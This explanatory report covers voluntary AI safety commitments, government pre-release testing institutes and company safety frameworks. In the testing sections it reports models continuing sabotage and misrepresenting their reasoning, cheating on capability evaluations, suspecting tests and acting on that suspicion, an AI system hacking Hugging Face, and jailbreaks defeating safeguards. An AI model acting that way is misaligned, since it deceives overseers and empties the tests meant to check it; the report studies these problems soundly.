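A zero is more damaging for other commitments. If a company promised to publish something, it broke that promise by not publishing it. Google described outside testing of its Gemini model but not the results, and Amazon did much the same with its red-teaming. Both lost a point for public reporting, where secrecy is a defence only if the results were dangerous to disclose. Wang and colleagues treat public reporting as the only commitment that requires publication, but companies also agreed to disclose their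 testing procedures under the red-teaming commitment. A reward for reporting flaws is also of little use if outsiders don't know it exists, so the low average for third-party reporting (34.4 percent, with eight companies at zero) probably means that many companies offered little.

The researchers did not check whether each flagship model was powerful enough for the commitments to apply, so some of the zeros may be for models the commitments did not cover.

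A point can also be misleading, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

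OpenAI got both points for rewarding people who report flaws. But a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Either the programme changed later in 2024 or the scorers read its terms more generously. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly, because the wording was loose enough that even a programme with many exclusions arguably complied.

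OpenAI also got full marks for red-teaming. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that the company rushed its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week, and that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Scorers who read only companies' own publications would miss this kind of information.

It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories in 2024, and six replied. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) summarises the findings as welcome progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but no clear sign of what the commitments themselves had changed. The later scores cannot settle this, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies as they were before signing. Their automated searches also covered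 anything a company had done since the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for work it had finished before signing.

### What the researchers would change

The first of Wang and colleagues' three recommendations is that future commitments should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it, unlike "protect children", which states neither.

They would also tailor the promises to each company. Sixteen very different companies signed essentially the same list, and a promise to guard model weights means little from a company that mostly doesn't develop models. The White House did better in 2024 with separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

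The third recommendation is to let the public verify what companies do. For instance, each company might publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did about each commitment and whether it would have done so anyway. Such reports would clarify many of the zero scores, though companies would still be reporting on themselves. Several companies had already published progress reports, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of the claims. Salesforce, for example, took credit for a reward programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

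Wang and colleagues praise a web page on which Anthropic listed all its voluntary commitments and what it had done about each. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the company had removed its Biden-era commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them. Anthropic now publishes an overview, last updated in July 2026, of how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. The company arranges the overview by theme, which makes it harder to check whether it has kept a particular promise.

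## Testing before release by government institutes

Under the White House commitments, companies tested their own models with help from experts they chose themselves. On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries, the EU and nine companies discussed a larger role for governments. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Some countries that had signed the summit's declaration, including China, were not in this group.

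*Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's summary of the outcome of the summit it hosted, reports that participants acknowledged the need to assess new models rigorously before and after release. Governments also recognised their "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders do some of this assessment. In a press release, the UK government called this a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

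The companies recognised the importance of working with governments on testing, but none promised to hand over a model. The statement does not specify how long before release a test should start or whether testers may work without the model's safeguards, and it gives no government the power to delay a release if the results are bad. Its firmest promise came from the British government, which had just launched an AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) and committed to having its tests ready for models due out in 2024.

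The statement also made each government responsible for ensuring that models developed in its own country were tested. Governments planned to share the results with other countries where the models would be used, if they could do so safely. Most of the nine companies were American, so the British institute would need the goodwill of the US government as well as of the companies.

### The dispute over early access

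Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said at Bletchley that governments and companies had reached a landmark agreement to test new models before their release. The Bletchley statement did not specify which tests the UK's AI Safety Institute would run, how long they would take, or what would happen if it found a risk. In February 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that the companies were pressing the institute for these details.

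In April 2024, *Politico* reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute access to models before release, though Google DeepMind was a partial exception. Anthropic's Jack Clark told *Politico* that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

The published statement didn't require companies to supply anything before launch day, or at all, so it doesn't support critics' claim that the companies went back on their word. The companies may have given Sunak firmer assurances in private, but if so, nobody has published them.

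Government institutes' access to frontier systems improved. UK AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it studied more than 30 of them in about two years, although it did not test all of them before release.

### From agreement to release

A test begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer. This is often a memorandum of understanding, which records what both sides intend to do but usually gives neither a right to sue.

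The developer then supplies a version of the model. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and an institute may have to test one checkpoint while the developer is still working on the next.

The testers also need to know what the model can do without its safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms that developers frequently supply the American institute with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. For example, a model might give useful answers to 2 out of 100 dangerous questions about biology with its safeguards on, and to 80 with them off. Testing it with safeguards on would show only how well the refusals held up against these particular testers. Someone who stole the weights or found a reliable way round the refusals could get useful answers to roughly 80 of the questions.

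The length of a test depends on the developer's launch schedule and on what the institute can negotiate. Neither the Bletchley statement nor the American announcement sets a minimum length, whereas company X's pledge specifies 30 days.

Both institutes test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In a cyber test, evaluators may give the model a simulated network to attack and record how far it gets. UK AISI also tests for sabotage. In one set of results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Claude Opus 4.6, and was much more likely to produce output that misrepresented its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either.

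The institute reports its findings to the developer. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, companies use UK AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, and the institute works closely with the national cyber security agency and defence scientists. In the US, specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The public may receive a summary of the findings or no information at all.

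After testing, the company decides whether to release the model. UK AISI is a research organisation inside a ministry, not a regulator, and NIST describes the American agreements as a way to encourage "voluntary product improvements". EU law requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, but the developers run or arrange those evaluations themselves.

An institute without a veto can still have a good deal of influence. If a company released a model after a government had privately warned it of a serious danger, it would find that decision hard to explain if something went wrong. This pressure is strongest when the warning is likely to become public, so an institute that publishes little gives up much of it.

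### The American agreements

The US set up its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time as the UK. On 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the safeguards.

The institutes published the report on their first joint test in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic had released the model. The American testers had tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and in most cases these defeated the safeguards. Other models of the time had the same weakness, and this one was much less capable than today's, so the release was probably defensible. Even so, the test had found a clear failure that the public heard about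 only after the model was on sale. A joint report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and continued the testing. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The five developers with agreements did not include Meta, which had taken part at Bletchley.

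By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. The total probably also includes some tests done after release, since the agreements cover those too. In the same month, UK AISI announced that it would share research findings with its Australian counterpart.

After AI agents broke into several companies' systems in the summer of 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). More than a month later, it had still not published the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then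 declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders cannot check whether a company has followed a framework they cannot read, though there may be good reasons to keep some details of cyber tests secret.

Before Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, the White House asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a *Politico* report described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official defended the request on the grounds that the companies were American, and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The launch was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British.

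The request fits the Bletchley statement, which left the testing of each model to its home country and did not promise other governments early access. But it makes British testing less dependable, since people in Britain may be able to use a model before British testers have access to it. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release that autumn, so the arrangement was not a permanent ban.

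In November, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the American institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The institute's budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the institute more attention and money.

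The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the institute's remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks". The examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. The remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The institute may find it awkward to publish bad results about American companies' models while helping to defend those companies abroad.

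In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to replace the voluntary system with mandatory independent testing and federal safety standards (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet on 25 March 2025, but did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Two weeks later it still had not published one, and Fortune (2025) noted that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for major new models.

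Google published an eight-page model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April the company replaced it with a 17-page version that gave the results of specific evaluations and concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. This version mentioned outside testers but did not name them, so readers could not tell whether UK AISI was one of them.

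On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety pledges, in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI published. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights (*60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, TIME, 2025). They asked the company to clarify what it had promised about deployment and working with government testers, and to set a timeline for publishing its safety evaluations (*Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*, MLex, 2025).

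In April, Google said that its March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental", that it had already run safety tests, and that it would publish the model card with the full launch. In August, it replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. It told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

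The "experimental" label is a weak defence, because Google released the model to all its free users within days. The critics have the better case on the model card, since a company that has finished its tests can usually summarise them by launch day. A month is a long time to wait for the card when anyone can already use the model, although a strict deadline might lead a company to rush its tests.

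It is less clear whether Google broke its commitments on government testing. The Bletchley statement supported testing before release but did not oblige Google to supply the model by that point, and Google's 2024 Seoul pledges could be read in different ways on what counts as deployment. The letter sensibly asked the company to clarify the term. The case also shows how little outsiders can check, since for five months the public did not know whether or when UK AISI had tested one of the most capable models in the world.

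### What a short test can miss

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. Testers who run 1,000 conversations have about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If people have a million conversations a day with the model, it will misbehave about 100 times a day. Good testers improve their odds by looking where trouble is most likely, but they need time to find those places. UK AISI acknowledged in its sabotage results that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

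Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, UK AISI reports that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. A model that seems to have solved a hard problem may have exploited a flaw in the task instead. Evaluators therefore have to review what the model did, which takes up more of a short testing period.

Institutes also have to choose which version of a model to test. Starting early gives them more time, but the developer may then train the model further, and the results may not hold for the version that is released. If they wait for the finished model, they test the version that will be released but have less time and less chance of persuading the company to change anything. By then, the company's own staff may also have been using the model for weeks or months.

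Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise during this internal deployment. A model secretly working against its developer could start running copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. As an example of what later testing can miss, Apollo, a private evaluator, says a test of the finished model could not have caught the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

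Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees, a service it hopes to provide. But its point about timing holds no matter who runs the tests, and it supports the clause in company X's pledge that schedules the tests before any internal deployment.

Testing also has risks. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI mention an incident during the institute's own testing as one of several that show AI agents do not always behave as their developers intend.

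### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators worry that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, a problem they call evaluation awareness. The test would then reveal little about how the model usually behaves.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested has already made tests less useful. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of how Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. It found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about how the model would behave elsewhere.

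UK AISI published more recent evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96 percent of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported this figure.

That figure comes from a single test of one model. The model considered the possibility that it was in a test in 96 percent of runs, but it did not necessarily conclude that it was. The figure also does not show that the model changed its behaviour. A cautious model might raise the question and then act as it would have anyway, as Anthropic instructs its models to do. It might also raise the question nearly as often in ordinary use, in which case its suspicions would not help it tell a test from real work.

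The figure means the testers could not assume the model believed their scenarios were real. If it behaved well, that may have been because it expected to be watched. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may also behave worse, because it sees no harm in attacking them.

Anthropic has tried to measure the effect more directly, using tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for cases in which Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. It found evidence of this in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated audits, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. UK AISI's 96 percent comes from a different test and measures something different, so the 43 percent is not a corrected version of it.

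cheema (2026), who discusses Anthropic's result in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company barely estimates how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. This is the most useful thing to know. One way to find out would be to run the same tasks many times while making the model more or less suspicious, for example by adding or removing clues that the setting is artificial, and then to compare what it does. If the results hardly change, the suspicion matters little. If the model misbehaves far more often when it thinks the task is real, its good test results are not worth much. Such experiments take time and often need access to the model's inner workings, and an institute with a few weeks before a launch may have neither.

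A lower figure in a future test might only mean that the model wrote down less of its reasoning. Testers often learn that a model suspects a test by reading that reasoning, so a model that wrote less could suspect tests just as often without their noticing. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

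## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

A test result is most useful when a company has already decided how to respond to it. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to make these decisions in advance and publish them in a safety framework. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Rishi Sunak called it a world first for so many leading AI companies from so many parts of the globe to agree to the same safety commitments.

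### The eight clauses

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments. The phrases in quotation marks are the ones that let a company use its own judgment.

| Clause | What the companies promised | What they left to their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess the risks of their frontier models, including before deployment | Whether to do so before and during training, and whether to consider outside evaluations (both "as appropriate") |
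| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close each model is | When a risk is "adequately mitigated", and whether to consult their home governments ("as appropriate") |
| III | Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased weights | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it | Whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue ("only if they assess") |
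| V | Keep investing in their ability to do all this | How much |
| VI | Keep to clauses I to V and assign staff and resources to them | What counts as "sufficient resources" |
| VII | Tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments | What to withhold as too dangerous or too commercially sensitive ("except insofar as") |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help assess their risks and their compliance | Whether to involve outsiders ("if at all") |

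Clause VIII is the easiest to keep, because a company that involves no outsiders in its risk assessments can comply by saying so. Clause II, on risk thresholds, is the most demanding. In the definitions at the end of the text, the companies also agreed that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so critics who object to a vague threshold are applying a standard the companies accepted.

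The companies could change their approach as the science developed, but they promised to announce any changes publicly and explain them. They also repeated most of the 2023 White House commitments. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises, especially the one to halt dangerous models, but told Computer Weekly that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Who published, and when

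The companies had until the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025 to meet the commitments, and the Midas Project graded all sixteen after that deadline. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that six had done so fully, four had done so partly and six had fallen short. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F, according to the Midas Project's press release in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Even companies that fully met the commitments therefore got no higher than a B-. The Midas Project also found risk thresholds vague at every company.

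01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia have joined the original sixteen companies. Officials added new signatories to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. In mid-March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve of the twenty as having published a framework, although xAI's was still a draft. The twelve were Magic, Nvidia and ten of the original signatories, matching the ten that the Midas Project had found fully or partly compliant.

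IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing that METR counted. In December 2025, METR still listed the same twelve companies.

Some of the missing companies have a partial excuse. The commitments apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer that has fallen behind could argue that it has no frontier models. But each company had promised by name to publish a framework, and could easily have written a short one explaining why its models were not dangerous. The excuse is also weak for Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), which still compete with the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies, found that neither had a framework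 in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Of the other seven, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had one, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed in Seoul, did not.

Frameworks can also change after publication. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

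### What China has instead

None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, had published a framework by the end of 2025. Chinese companies have made their safety commitments mostly within China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of AI Safety Commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A revised version in July 2025, which five more companies signed, mentions preventing the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". The passages quoted in the paper cover testing, as clause I of the Seoul text does, but not thresholds. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but has not published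 the results.

The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework comes from a nonprofit research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote it with the social enterprise Concordia AI in July 2025. Its yellow lines are early warnings that call for extra protection and oversight, and its red lines can lead to restrictions on further development or release. One red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and the framework names the benchmarks developers should use to test for this. Most Western frameworks are less specific about tests. But the institute offers its framework as an example for developers to adopt, so a company that crosses one of the lines has not broken a promise.

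Chinese law is stricter than the Seoul text in one respect. Since August 2023, it has required companies whose public AI services could influence opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment mostly covers content, such as whether the model upholds socialist values and avoids discrimination, rather than weapons or loss of control. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks and make frameworks compulsory. For now, a company whose government already checks its models may see little point in writing its own rules. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity".

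### What a framework contains

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 and finds nine elements that many share.

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would make a model severely dangerous | 9 |
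| Weight security | How it will protect the model's files from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will stop users from misusing the model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will not release a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building one | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How testers will bring out everything the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
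| Accountability | Who oversees the framework | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

Naver, Cohere and Nvidia are the three companies without capability thresholds. The Seoul text allowed other kinds of thresholds, such as estimates of risk, so this alone does not show that they broke clause II. But without a capability threshold, it is hard to connect a model's test results to a decision about the model.

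The frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Some companies also test whether a model could copy itself across servers, manipulate people on a large scale, or deceive its developers. Others define the danger differently. Cohere's framework covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. It leaves out self-replicating AI, arguing that studies of that risk lack mature methods and clear theories of how it would cause harm.

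### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021.

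The fixed year in OpenAI's definition is a good choice because a model does not count as less dangerous when a competitor has already released a similar one. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so if two companies release equally dangerous models, each can say that its own is not unique.

OpenAI's staff check whether a model has reached the level by running evaluations meant to bring out its full abilities. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges which level the model has reached. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a trial with novices, of the kind Karnofsky describes, on the flagship model it assessed in 2026. The committee therefore has to use less direct tests to infer what a novice could do.

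If the model is rated High, OpenAI must protect it with suitable security during development and must not deploy it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The safeguards against misuse are meant to detect harmful use, limit the most dangerous help to trusted users, and make the model resist jailbreaks. Staff describe these measures in a second report, the committee makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. They can decide without the committee, though the board may reverse the decision.

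OpenAI's framework clearly links capabilities to safeguards, but it requires only that the safeguards work "sufficiently", which leaves the standard to the company. If testers get past the refusals in one attempt out of fifty, the framework has no number to compare that result with. It also lists particular safeguards only as possibilities. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from Zach Stein-Perlman's project tracking AI companies, praises the new structure but criticizes OpenAI for never stating how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

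The threshold has still affected what OpenAI does. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests, bringing in outside experts and adding security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach Critical for hacking, a level at which the framework requires safeguards even during development.

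### How good the frameworks are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, and adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. How a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who is in charge each count for a quarter of the total. On each criterion, a company gets 0 percent for not mentioning the matter, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. A company that says it "may consider" a measure scores lower than one that says it will take it. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

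In the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. Safety frameworks were one of the six areas covered, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

| Company | Framework score, SaferAI researchers (2025) | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute (2026) |
|---|---|---|
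| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 18% | not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | not graded |
| Nvidia | 16% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Magic | 11% | not graded |
| Naver | 10% | not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | not graded |
| Alibaba | no framework | D- |
| Z.ai | no framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | no framework | F |
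| Mistral | no framework | F |

The two sets of results are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though its own panel did the grading. SaferAI had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Having dedicated safety teams helped Alibaba and Z.ai earn a D-.

The low percentages partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since airlines and nuclear operators developed their practices over decades, often after accidents. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already promised. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company copying the best provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18. Some of the best provisions come from companies outside the leading group, which may find it easier to make promises they don't expect to have to act on.

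The gaps are in important areas. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk. All twelve scored zero on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Measures against loss of control had a median score of 6 percent, mostly because companies described research they hoped to do. Amazon described its security in nearly three pages and named its encryption standards, while xAI stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

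These scores rate the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Google DeepMind scored just below Meta on SaferAI's criteria, largely because its framework leaves more to discretion. However, AI Lab Watch, which looked at safety practice more widely, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

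Companies defend their loose wording in the frameworks themselves. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility across different models while the science of assessing them is young. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and illustrative, and so attaches no acceptable level of risk to them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed threshold could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The first two arguments justify revising thresholds often, but they do not justify omitting the explanations for revisions that the companies promised in Seoul.

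Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and neither clearly justified the parts it weakened. Google's threshold for automated AI research used to give doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example, but now refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. Google also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic explained at length why it was weakening its promise to pause.

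Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The promises to pause had eroded, but the leading companies' frameworks had otherwise become more comprehensive as legal deadlines approached. The reviewers still found few numerical thresholds and little independent auditing.

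### Why thresholds are hard to fix and hard to breach

To set a good threshold, a company has to work backwards from a harm it won't accept to a model capability it can test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), there are no clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable or for linking capabilities to risk.

xAI set its limit for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company specifies what probability of such harm it would accept. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 0.01 deaths a year. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be 100. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's framework which of these risks the company would accept.

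New abilities may also arrive in a different order than the drafters expected. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for hacking only if it can automate attacks. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman worries that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it can automate their work, and so become dangerous before it reaches the threshold. A model can also become more dangerous after release, as attackers find better ways to use it or it becomes cheaper to use. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for monitoring such changes.

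All this makes vague thresholds attractive, because they are hard to breach. If 5 percent of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task without a model and 12 percent could with it, one evaluator might call that "meaningful uplift" because the success rate more than doubled, while another might disagree because 88 percent still fail. Both readings would be reasonable, and under a voluntary framework the company chooses between them when it has a finished model to sell. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, so most of the frameworks do not meet the standard that thresholds should be checkable.

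xAI's experience shows why a company might prefer to avoid numbers. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI had broken no rule in force, because the thresholds had only ever appeared in a draft. But outsiders could see that the model had crossed them, which they could not have done if the draft had referred to "meaningful uplift".

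Even a precise threshold may not give a useful warning. One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI is among the few that an outsider with access to the company's records could check. A model crosses it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and by keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI could therefore be certain it had crossed the threshold only after months of progress at that pace.

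## Promises not to build or release a model

A model that crosses a threshold usually needs more safeguards, but sometimes the available ones are not enough. The companies in Seoul promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The promise has no exception for a company whose rivals continue to develop or deploy such models.

Six of the twelve published frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 had conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia had conditions only for halting development, and Cohere had neither. Meta's wording was among the plainest: if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, "we will stop development".

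### Anthropic's pause, before and after

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

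Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy first. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance and extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Both times, it kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

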